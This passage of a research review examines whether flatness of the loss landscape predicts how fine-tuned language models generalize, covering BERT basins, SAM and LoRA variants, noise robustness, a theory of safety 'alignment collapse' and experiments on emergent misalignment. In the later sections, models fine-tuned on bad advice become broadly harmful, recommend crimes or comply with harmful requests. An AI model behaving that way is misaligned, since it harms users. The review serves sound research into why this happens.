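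Sharpness was a much weaker predictor in their comparison. They used the worst-case measure of Keskar and colleagues, so the result agrees with the weak worst-case correlations of Andriushchenko and colleagues but doesn't explain the average-case ones. For roughly bell-shaped data, a $\tau$ of 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.79, which is at least as large as the one for basins. I wouldn't rank it above the basin measure, because it is the best of twelve variants, chosen after the results were known, and was computed on only half the models. But nobody has shown that basins predict better than every kind of sharpness on these models.

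The small basin might be flatter, which would connect the two findings but explain only part of the correlations. Models in it do worse on word overlap and slightly worse on MNLI but tend to do better on the constituent pairs, and the average-case correlations have the signs expected if the small basin is flatter. A random half of the models would include only about six from the small basin, so only about a fifth of all pairs would contain one model from each basin. Even if the small-basin model were flatter in every such pair, that would contribute only about −0.2 to $\tau$. The relationship must therefore also hold among models within the large basin.

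### What basin membership can predict

Basin membership might help with forecasting because it becomes visible before training ends. Juneja and colleagues clustered 100 QQP models into two groups at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the middle of either group moved closer to its centre as training continued, while some shortcut-using models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group. So an early measurement predicts the final basin for runs already well inside one, but not for borderline cases.

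To use this, a developer needs other runs for comparison, because the convexity gap is measured between two models. The developer also needs some test of behaviour, because the gap sorts models into groups without showing which group uses the shortcut. With a test like HANS, it may be simpler to run it on the early checkpoint directly. But the gap could show that a set of runs has split even when nobody has thought of the right diagnostic questions. It can be computed from the training loss alone, and gaps computed that way also closely tracked accuracy on HANS.

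The two MNLI groups also differ in ordinary accuracy, by 2.5 times the main group's standard deviation. On QQP, ordinary accuracy separates the groups more cleanly than the diagnostic set does. So the basins may partly reflect how well each run learned its task, in which case these models are not truly tied. Distance between the weights also clusters the models about as clearly as the convexity gap does, so the barriers may not be the essential feature.

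The pattern may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, did much better on HANS, and Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups when they fine-tuned it. The groups also mostly disappeared in BERT when they trained the new classifier before the rest of the network. A randomly initialized classifier produces large, arbitrary gradients in the pretrained weights at the start, which could push runs into different basins. Fine-tuning a chat model adds no new classifier, so it lacks this source of randomness. LoRA has its own random initialization, but the product $BA$ starts at zero.

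Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two groups of models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so the basins are connected. Models along these paths did worse on HANS. They comment that gradient descent found the better-generalizing models even though many shortcut-using models share the same low-loss region. This is weak evidence against predicting generalization from volume alone, since a path between two models does not measure how much volume the models using each strategy occupy.

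In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found where in the network the models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst MNLI models on the word-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed when both models came from the same group. When they came from different groups, accuracy hardly changed if the join was early but fell sharply if it was in roughly the last quarter of the network. The models appear to build similar features in the earlier layers but use them differently in the later ones.

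Brown and colleagues needed only MNLI examples to see this, so measurements on data like the training data can reveal a difference that matters on other data. That is encouraging for anyone trying to diagnose breadth from medical prompts alone. But Brown and colleagues already knew which group each model belonged to and did not try to classify unlabelled models. MNLI's overlapping sentence pairs may also exercise the relevant part of the network in a way that medical questions would not.

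### Flatter pretraining, better transfer

The strongest result in favour of flatness comes from pretraining. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared language models trained to fill in a missing word from its context. Among models with almost the same pretraining loss, those with a lower Hessian trace did better on later tasks. For these tasks, the researchers either trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features or fine-tuned the whole model.

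The experiments used artificial text to make the losses truly equal. The text came from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that emits words), and OPT, an existing language model restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. Knowing how the text was generated made it possible to calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach. The supply of text was also unlimited, which removed the gap between training loss and loss on new text. Models near the minimum therefore predict the missing words almost identically, and any difference between them lies in how they compute those predictions.

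They produced such models in three ways:

1. **Training for longer.** After the loss had stopped falling, the trace continued to decline and accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6 points with the grammar and 4.0 points with the Markov model.
2. **Using a larger network.** On the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To compare traces fairly, they treated each small model as a large one with duplicated weights.
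3. **Changing the training objective.** They gave one model of 235 million weights ordinary training and another an extra objective designed to spoil its features without raising its loss. Both had a loss of 3.20. The ordinary model had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7%, against 19.34 and 50.2% for the spoiled one.

These comparisons control loss much better than the BERT experiments do, and in all three, flatter models had more transferable features. A theorem suggests why, but the models in each comparison also differed in training time, size or objective.

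In the theorem, a one-layer transformer must predict a hidden bracket in a string that has equal numbers of left and right brackets. One solution counts the brackets with two neurons, another combines many random features, and both predict perfectly. For squared error, a neuron that contributes $c$ to the output adds at least an amount proportional to $|c|$ to the trace. A single neuron can produce a correct output of 1 with $c = 1$. Two neurons that contribute 2 and −1 partly cancel to give the same output, but their lower bound on the trace is three times as high. Unlike the counting solution, the random solution has many such cancellations, so the flattest solution is the one that counts, and it transfers to a new counting task. The network in the proof has no biases, a case in which Wen and colleagues also found that all the flattest solutions generalize.

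Liu and colleagues also prove that SGD moves towards flatter solutions in this setting. When a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones exactly, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, so solutions with less gradient fluctuation are the ones with a lower Hessian trace. This fits with the opposite result in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, where uneven label noise broke the link between fluctuation and curvature. However, the drift is slow, and the number of steps it needs grows as $1/\eta^2$ for learning rate $\eta$. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore multiplies the steps by a hundred.

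Several differences could explain why flatness predicted generalization well here and poorly on BERT. Liu and colleagues measured how useful a model's features were after it received new labelled examples, while McCoy and colleagues tested which rule each model already followed, without new examples. A model could have excellent features for grammar and still use word overlap to answer. Liu and colleagues' later tasks also mostly used text from the same source as the pretraining text, and they leave systematic out-of-distribution tests to future work. Their theory also requires a model that has reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, while fine-tuning uses a small dataset and stops early. A medical fine-tune tested on marriage questions looks more like BERT on HANS than like the models Liu and colleagues studied.

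### Matching the loss of image models

One way to remove differences in loss is to compare all runs at the same loss. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues did this in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024), using image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They first trained networks at various constant learning rates, then continued on the same data at a lower rate. They call the second stage fine-tuning, although it involves no new task. For each run, they estimated test error and sharpness at a training loss of 0.0006 by interpolating between the checkpoints just before and after the loss crossed that value. They measured sharpness as the average size of the gradient on a batch.

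Overall, sharper networks tended to make more test errors, and this was also true among runs that continued from the same checkpoint. Between runs from different checkpoints, the relationship could vanish or reverse. Two groups of runs had similar test error, though one was almost twice as sharp as the other. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that sharpness and generalization are not directly correlated across starting checkpoints.

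Fine-tuned versions of one language model share a starting point, so they resemble the case where the correlation held. But the runs from one checkpoint differed in their second learning rate, which could have affected both sharpness and error. The experiment supports matching the loss before comparing sharpness, but its test images came from the same source as its training images, so it offers little evidence about how broadly a model generalizes.

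### Larger language models since 2025

Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the BERT design on a larger language model. Such a study would fine-tune one model with many seeds, match the runs on loss, and compare their sharpness with their behaviour on unrelated inputs. LoRA is the most common form of fine-tuning, but according to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, researchers had barely discussed by 2025 whether sharpness correlates with generalization in it.

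Some recent results link flatness to performance on new data, but they don't compare models that tie on loss. *TuneAhead* (2026) measures a language model's average-case sharpness after a short trial run and uses it as one predictor of how full fine-tuning will turn out. It reports that this measure reliably separates datasets that lead to good generalization from those that lead to overfitting. That helps in choosing between datasets, but the medical question holds the dataset fixed. Outside language models, *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found moderate to strong correlations between sharpness and error on five of six test sets from new sources. The comparison mixes models trained with and without SAM, so sharpness may partly indicate whether a model was trained with SAM. Every test set also involves the same task, telling real speech from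 fake.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) comes closer to Juneja and colleagues' experiment. It connects language models trained with two optimizers, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and the newer Muon, by a path of several straight segments. Along the path, loss on text from the training source stayed close to the average of the two ends, while loss on text from other sources fell below the ends' average on part of every path. Models with similar loss on their own data thus differed in how well they predicted other text, and the best ones lay between the trained models. Similarly, Juneja and colleagues found that mixing two models inside the shortcut basin lowered the loss on HANS, though it did not consistently raise accuracy.

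*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the closest recent test of sharpness itself, checks whether Liu and colleagues' finding holds for fine-tuned language models. It compares the Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness, with the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. Across runs of different lengths, and after adjusting for loss, sharper models tended to score higher on the fine-tuning task (a correlation of 0.34) and to keep slightly less of their general ability, as measured by IFEval (−0.19).

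The relationship was stronger when the optimizer changed. Across eight models, one trained with AdamW and one with Muon on each of four datasets, the rank correlation between trace and IFEval score was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for loss. The Muon model was flatter and scored higher on all four datasets. With eight models, a correlation of −0.71 just misses the usual 5% significance threshold. Muon could also preserve general ability for reasons unrelated to flatness, much as a low learning rate did in CLIP.

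If the pattern carried over to harmful fine-tuning, the flatter model would have changed less outside its training task and so would be the narrower one, contrary to the earlier guess that the narrow solution would be sharper. However, IFEval tests whether a model can still follow instructions, and a model might do that while being broadly misaligned. The broadly misaligned GPT-4o models of Betley and colleagues, for example, could still give coherent answers while recommending crimes.

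## What happens when fine-tuning is made flatter or noisier

Correlations across finished models don't show whether flatness itself changes how a model behaves outside its training task. Training the same model with and without pressure towards flatness tests this more directly. Researchers have done this with many language models, but mostly to raise scores on the fine-tuning task.

### Gains from flatter fine-tuning

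Bahri and colleagues brought SAM to language models. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider it well established that SAM also improves language models' performance on new data. Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation needed for SAM's second gradient. At each step, the method of Cheng and colleagues picks some layers at random, favouring those with large gradients, and freezes the others. On a large language model, it computes gradients for about 21% of the weights and still ranks first among the methods they compared.

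The versions for LoRA are newer. *5% > 100%* (2026) describes attention to flat minima in LoRA fine-tuning as "still in its infancy". One method it covers, Bi-LoRA, avoids SAM's doubled computation by training a second adapter to supply the harmful perturbation while the first learns the task. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, avoid computing the second gradient by reusing a running average of earlier perturbations. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium this way took 4.8 hours, compared with 4.3 for plain LoRA and 9.1 without the shortcut.

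| Model and test | LoRA | EFlat-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, six tasks with few training examples | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, eight language-understanding tasks | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, writing text from data | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, writing text from data | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, science questions | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, questions about photographs | 50.7 | 51.7 |

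(The GPT-2 scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. The other rows are mostly accuracies.)

These gains are modest and uneven. Two of the eight tasks in the second row account for about two thirds of its improvement. The Qwen-VL-Chat rows show results for the best of four perturbation sizes on each task. With the same size of 0.1 on each task, the method scored 90.0 and 50.6, no better than LoRA. Deng and colleagues attribute the gains to lower sharpness, but these comparisons include only task scores, not sharpness. Their method also perturbs only $B$, so the solution may still be sharp outside the row space of $A$.

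More importantly, every row reports results on held-out examples of the task the model trained on, so none shows whether the flatter model behaves differently on an unrelated subject. The nearest evidence from fine-tuning is an experiment that Cheng and colleagues cite, in which combining SAM with AdamW reduced forgetting when a language model learned new material in stages. This concerns behaviour outside the current task, but not misalignment.

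There is clearer evidence that an optimizer can be steered toward some low-rank solutions over others that are equally accurate. In matrix sensing, the goal is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from noisy measurements. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, find that measurement noise can displace solutions of the same rank by different amounts, depending on the curvature around each one. Steering training by that curvature reduced the displacement by 18 to 29% for one type of measurement and by 87 to 89% for another, without loss of accuracy. However, the noise here is in the data, and all the solutions estimate the same matrix, whereas two fine-tuned language models can give different answers to questions that their training data don't cover.

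### Adding noise to what training learned

SAM trains a model to withstand the worst small change to its weights, which may not help it withstand large random ones. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with training under random weight noise, using image classifiers and scaling the noise to the largest weight in each filter. SAM did better than noise training when the test noise was small and worse when it was large. At the highest noise level in their main comparison, accuracy was 47.1% with ordinary training and 61.4% with noise training, but noise training lowered accuracy without noise from 79.3% to 77.1%. The best training noise was slightly stronger than the test noise. LoRA methods that use random noise may therefore find different solutions from those that use worst-case perturbations, although both aim for flatness.

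Li and Chen (2026), in *SKILL2STEER*, tested the effect of noise on something close to an adapter. They trained a network to turn a written description of a skill, such as how to search for information, into a low-rank shift of Qwen3-8B's internal activations. They scored the model's answers to retrieval questions, not its loss. Replacing the trained shift with a random one of the same size lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 37.3% in one run and 40.2% in another, compared with 40.5% for no shift. Adding random noise to the trained shift barely lowered accuracy.

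But the shift was fragile to changes in strength along its own direction. At half the trained strength, the model mostly went back to its old behaviour, and at one and a half times, it broke down completely. Testing with random noise alone would not have revealed this fragility.

The shift was also less specific than its training suggested. A description of the wrong skill worked as well as a description of the right one, because the model had learned a general habit of searching first and then answering briefly. So a broadly useful behaviour can survive random noise. But the experiment had no narrow behaviour for comparison, and it perturbed activations, whereas the usual flatness measures perturb weights.

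### Noise-robust basins

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model. They then tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. The scores hardly changed up to a certain noise level, then collapsed beyond it. Chen, Wei and colleagues call the stable region around a model's weights a basin, whereas Juneja and colleagues used the term for groups of models joined by low-loss paths.

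The floor is flat partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, so a model can lose confidence without losing points. The curve was smooth when Chen and colleagues used likelihood-based benchmarks. Scoring actual answers is arguably better for predicting harmful behaviour, but it hides gradual changes that a sharpness measure would detect.

In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusing harmful requests was as wide as the one for general ability, but the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the refusal basin was much narrower. All the models failed almost immediately when the researchers moved the weights in the worst direction they could find instead of a random one.

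Random noise can miss a dangerous direction because it is spread over so many directions. Noise of 0.001 per weight moves the model only about 0.01 within any particular 100 directions, however large the noise is in total. A fine-tuning update of length 1, with a tenth of that length in those directions, moves the model 0.1 along them, which is ten times as far.

The weight changes from real fine-tuning fall between random and worst-case changes in the damage they do. Chen and colleagues rescaled the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning to the length of the random perturbations. The change from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved like a random direction. The change from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, did damage sooner. The change from ten steps on harmful data quickly destroyed refusals but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge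 intact. The width of a basin under random noise therefore doesn't determine how much a given dataset will change the model.

They also derive a guarantee that, unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, can cover behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Let $p$ be the average score of the original model under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance $\|\Delta\|$, the average score under the same noise is at least

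$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The score can be anything bounded, including harmlessness on questions about marriage. The reason is simple: if the two clouds of noisy models overlap heavily, no test can score them very differently.

The guarantee is too weak to use. With the researchers' example values for Qwen2.5-7B, $\sigma = 0.003$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved a total distance of 0.0038. At 0.84, the distance in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, it is practically zero. The ratio of distance to noise also determines the Gaussian PAC-Bayes penalty, but that bound can still be useful at a much larger ratio because it uses the fine-tuned model's measured performance on thousands of examples, while the only information this guarantee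 uses about the fine-tuned model is how far its weights moved.

Chen and colleagues then tried to widen the basin by adding noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 during pretraining. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca in the ordinary way. It lost less of its earlier ability than models pretrained with Adam, SAM or a form of dropout, and the models that tolerated noise better also forgot less. This supports a link between noise robustness and keeping old behaviour, but because they added the noise during pretraining, it doesn't show what happens when noise is added during fine-tuning.

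### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model less robust to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks afterwards. We would expect the opposite if training noise gradually moved a model towards flatter regions, and Chen and colleagues do report that basins widen over pretraining.

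To find the cause, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of each weight's initial distribution. They measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on web text. For a fixed amount of noise, the increase in perplexity grew steadily with the length of pretraining. The same happened with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighed the improvement from further pretraining.

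Their simplest theoretical model shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network of width $d$ learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2$, but noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the new feature, which raises the expected loss by $2d\sigma^2 s$. With $d = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 from noise, for a net reduction of 3. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds 0.10, so once the network has learned the strong features, more training makes the perturbed model worse.

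The two findings may be compatible, since one team counted correct answers and the other measured prediction error. A model could become more confident, so that it takes more noise to change its answers, while its loss becomes more sensitive to noise. The models also differ, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues did not see the harmful effect in OLMo models with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that longer pretraining lowered the trace of the Hessian. Springer, Goyal and colleagues see no conflict with that result, because Liu and colleagues' models had reached the lowest possible loss, which web-scale models rarely do.

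The learning rate may again be involved, since *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fragility to learning-rate decay late in pretraining, which raises sharpness, rather than to the number of tokens alone. Every run in the small-model experiments ended at a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate cannot explain the trend, but longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, which may have contributed.

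Flattening the starting model seems to reduce forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with SAM, higher learning rates or a shorter decay period. All three reduced forgetting after later training, by up to 80%. A short extra phase of SAM on an existing OLMo-2 model with one billion weights reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. This is the best evidence that flatness can limit side effects, but it concerns the starting model's flatness on broad text, not the fine-tuned model's flatness on a narrow dataset.

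### A theory of alignment collapse

A model's safety could be fragile even if fine-tuning at first avoids the weights that matter for it. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied overtraining) propose that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of training towards those weights (2026). Their argument has four steps.

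1. Suppose the original model gives safe answers with exactly the ideal probabilities. The safety loss, measured on those answers, then has zero gradient, and a small weight change $\Delta$ raises it by about $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix on safety prompts. Suppose also that a few sensitive directions account for almost all of $F$.
2. Suppose the first fine-tuning gradient $g$ has almost no component along those directions. A straight step would then do little harm.
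3. Gradient descent with very small steps follows a curve. After time $t$ the weights have moved by
$$\Delta(t) = -tg + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3),$$
where $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.
4. Suppose $Hg$ does have a component along the sensitive directions, of size at least $\gamma$ when weighted by the safety curvature. The displacement along them then grows as $\gamma t^2/2$. Putting this into the quadratic cost gives a safety loss of about $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

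A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the mechanism. Both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is $-a - cab$ and the safety loss is $\frac12b^2$. The first gradient step changes only $a$, which doesn't affect the safety loss, but as $a$ grows, the product term starts to change $b$ too. Early in training, at time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $c^2t^4/8$. It grows sixteenfold each time $t$ doubles, so harm that is too small to notice at first can seem to arrive suddenly.

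However, the published proof does not establish this growth as a lower bound. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order $\|\Delta\|^3$. Because the weights move a distance proportional to $t$, this error can be of order $t^3$. Early in training, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the error can exceed the $t^4$ term.

The gap matters, because the conclusion can fail even when all the assumptions hold. Keep the fine-tuning loss of the two-weight model and change only the safety loss:

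| Safety loss | Curvature at the start | Early growth |
|---|---|---|
| $\frac12b^2$ | 1 along $b$ | $c^2t^4/8$ |
| $\frac12(b - \frac c2a^2)^2$ | 1 along $b$ | proportional to $t^8$ |
| $\frac12(b + \frac c2a^2)^2$ | 1 along $b$ | $c^2t^4/2$ |

In the second row, the safe settings lie on a curve that bends the same way as the training path, so the model stays almost perfectly safe. In the third row, the curve bends the other way, and the harm is four times as large as in the first row. A $t^4$ lower bound therefore needs a further assumption about how the safe region bends.

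**Flatness of the fine-tuning loss cannot distinguish these three cases**, because the loss is the same in all three. Even $\gamma$ depends on the safety objective, since it measures how strongly $Hg$ points in directions that matter for safety. Mild curvature towards those directions can do a lot of harm, while sharp curvature in directions irrelevant to safety can do none.

Flatness does limit this mechanism. If $H$ were zero, the path would be straight and this drift would vanish. But SAM has only a small effect in the two-weight model. It computes the gradient a distance $\rho$ uphill, which changes $b$ from about $ct^2/2$ to about $c(t^2/2 - \rho t)$ when $c$ is small. With $\rho = 0.05$ and the first safety loss in the table, the safety loss at $t = 1$ is 19% lower than without SAM. Before $t = 0.05$ it is higher, because SAM's uphill step makes the gradient on $b$ nonzero from the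 start.

### How the theory was tested

Springer, Lee and colleagues tested two simpler claims instead of measuring the $t^4$ growth or the coupling $\gamma$, which they consider too computationally demanding. First, they estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each module's gradients to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few directions dominated. Some of this concentration may come from the method, because with one gradient per answer, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

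Second, they fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. From each finished weight change $\Delta$, they computed an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ in compressed form. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the ratings for five of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA / full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA / full |
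|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 / 3.42 | 1.10 / 1.38 |
| Ordinary instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.15 / 3.68 | 1.18 / 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 / 3.86 | 2.46 / 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 / 3.98 | 4.89 / 4.51 |

In full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The selected instructions made both models much more harmful, but their overlap scores did not clearly separate them from benign data. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. This is a serious limitation because experiments on emergent misalignment usually use LoRA.

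The ratings also conflict with the claim that degradation is unavoidable. With LoRA, training on dialogue summaries or mathematics did not make Llama more harmful. Training on mathematics made Qwen nearly as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, although Springer, Lee and colleagues group mathematics with the low-overlap datasets.

The overlap score requires the finished weight change, so it can only diagnose a model after training. It also doesn't test the bending mechanism, since training on bad medical advice might push directly into sensitive directions from the first step, in which case the safety loss would grow as $t^2$. And agreeing to harmful requests is different from emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Still, the score is closer than sharpness on medical data to what we would need to predict breadth, because its curvature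 comes from prompts about the behaviour we want to preserve.

### Would flatter fine-tuning be narrower or broader?

Searches found no experiment that tested weight noise, SAM or a flat version of LoRA on emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at similar or lower training loss, but changing the schedule does not change flatness in a controlled way.

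The results on forgetting give a mild reason to expect flatter fine-tuning to change behaviour more narrowly, since models that started out flatter kept more of their earlier behaviour. But a flatness penalty such as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) could make the change broader when the training data mix bad medical advice with harmless answers on other subjects. If giving bad advice only on medical questions requires precisely set weights, SAM would penalize that solution, and the model might give bad advice on other subjects too or fail to learn the bad medical advice.

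A flatness penalty computed only on medical data may not affect breadth. In the two toy models from the discussion of PAC-Bayes bounds, ordinary training never moves the weight that affects only answers outside medicine. SAM's perturbation and random noise don't give the medical loss a gradient along that weight either, so flatter training reaches the same solutions, narrow in one model and broad in the other. Flatter fine-tuning shouldn't generally favour either outcome. To influence breadth directly, the penalty would have to include the loss on examples outside medicine.

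## Broad and narrow misalignment as a test

Emergent misalignment is a natural test of whether flatness predicts generalization, because models that give equally bad medical advice can behave very differently on other subjects. Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in 2026, and several later papers summarize their findings.

### Is the broad solution easier to reach?

Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment takes a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution, according to Kaczér and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the general solution as much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report the same conclusion but object that this and similar studies use varied data and optimization setups.

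A volume account would predict both findings. A prior centred on the pretrained weights gives smaller changes more probability, and a more stable solution plausibly has more low-loss volume around it. Both properties would lower the broad solution's free energy and tighten its PAC-Bayes bound. But the same findings could arise even if volume had no influence on training.

Suppose weight $a$ makes a model harmful on every subject and weight $m$ makes it harmful only on medicine, but pretraining has left the medical-only route half as strong. The medical loss is

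$$L = \tfrac12\left(a + \tfrac12 m - 1\right)^2,$$

and the harm on other subjects is $a$. The narrow solution is $(0, 2)$. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ moves twice as far along $a$ as along $m$, because the loss falls twice as steeply that way. It ends at $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is mostly broad. This is also the solution closest to the start, at a distance of 0.89 compared with 2 for the narrow one.

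The Hessian of this loss is the same everywhere, so no solution is flatter than another. A noise test can still make the narrow solution look less stable, depending on how it scales the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise on each weight | Rise in loss, broad (0.8, 0.4) | Rise in loss, narrow (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 10% of that weight's change | 0.0034 | 0.0050 |
| 10% of the length of the whole update | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |

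In the last row, the narrow solution looks five times as sharp only because its update is longer, so it receives more noise. The broad solution's greater stability may therefore only reflect its smaller update, unless the test controls for update size.

Volume and gradient descent also favour the broad solution here, but for different reasons. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the posterior density is about five times as high at the broad solution as at the narrow one. Gradient descent reaches the broad solution because it follows the steepest route, without any sampling. Changing the optimizer can separate the two explanations. If $m$ has four times the learning rate of $a$, training ends at $(0.5, 1)$ and the harm on other subjects falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although the loss, the prior and every volume stay the same. The equivalent experiment on a language model would be to change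 the relative learning rates of different layers and check whether the breadth of generalization changes.

Converting stability into volume is also risky. If the broad solution tolerated 1% more movement than the narrow one in each of a million independent directions, its volume would be larger by a factor of about $e^{9{,}950}$. At equal loss, sampling by volume would then almost never produce the narrow solution, even if a noise test showed only a slight difference between the two. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports a modest bias for gradient descent, so these volume ratios are a poor guide to how often training reaches each solution.

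Nadaf measured curvature along directions connected with emergent misalignment. He extracted eight directions shared by the weight changes in three published misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then measured how quickly a loss based on the model's behaviour rose along them. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, so there was no sign of the degenerate flatness of a loss like $w^4$. The total curvature along the shared directions was 6.9 times that along eight random directions, and a few of the shared directions accounted for most of it.

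This result from one model is evidence against the idea that training drifts into broad misalignment along a direction that hardly affects behaviour. It does not show that the broad solution is sharper than the narrow one, because the curvature of the loss was measured around the original model and compared with the curvature along random directions. Fine-tuning follows gradients, which tend to lie in directions of high curvature, so a harmless fine-tune might also move the model in such directions.

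### Different schedules, similar outcomes

If several solutions fit the same data, changing the learning-rate schedule might change which one training reaches. Zhang and colleagues checked how misalignment varies with training loss, then tested for this effect. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and some versions of the smaller Phi-4. The datasets included insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and car maintenance.

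In most cases, misalignment on unrelated questions rose as the training loss fell. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so halving the loss added about as much misalignment late in training as early on. In some runs, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. Models were also fine-tuned on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from narrow fine-tuning itself, whatever the quality of the answers.

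For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. A restart or a period at a high rate could push the weights from one low-loss region into another.

They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Their Max Score Difference is the largest gap in alignment score among these pairs, with scores ranging from 0 to 100. A large value could mean that a schedule had led to a better-aligned solution.

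| Question set | Questions | Max difference, alignment | Max difference, harmlessness | Correlation of loss with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 0.42 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.84 |

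(A positive correlation means that runs with higher loss were better aligned.)

The differences of 10 to 19 points on the small question sets are probably noise. With 29 runs there are 406 pairs, and the largest of so many differences would be well above zero even if all the runs were equally aligned. The largest difference also shrank steadily as the number of questions grew. On the largest sets, when one run had a lower loss than another, its score was at most about four points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedules produced no meaningfully better-aligned solution at equal or lower loss.

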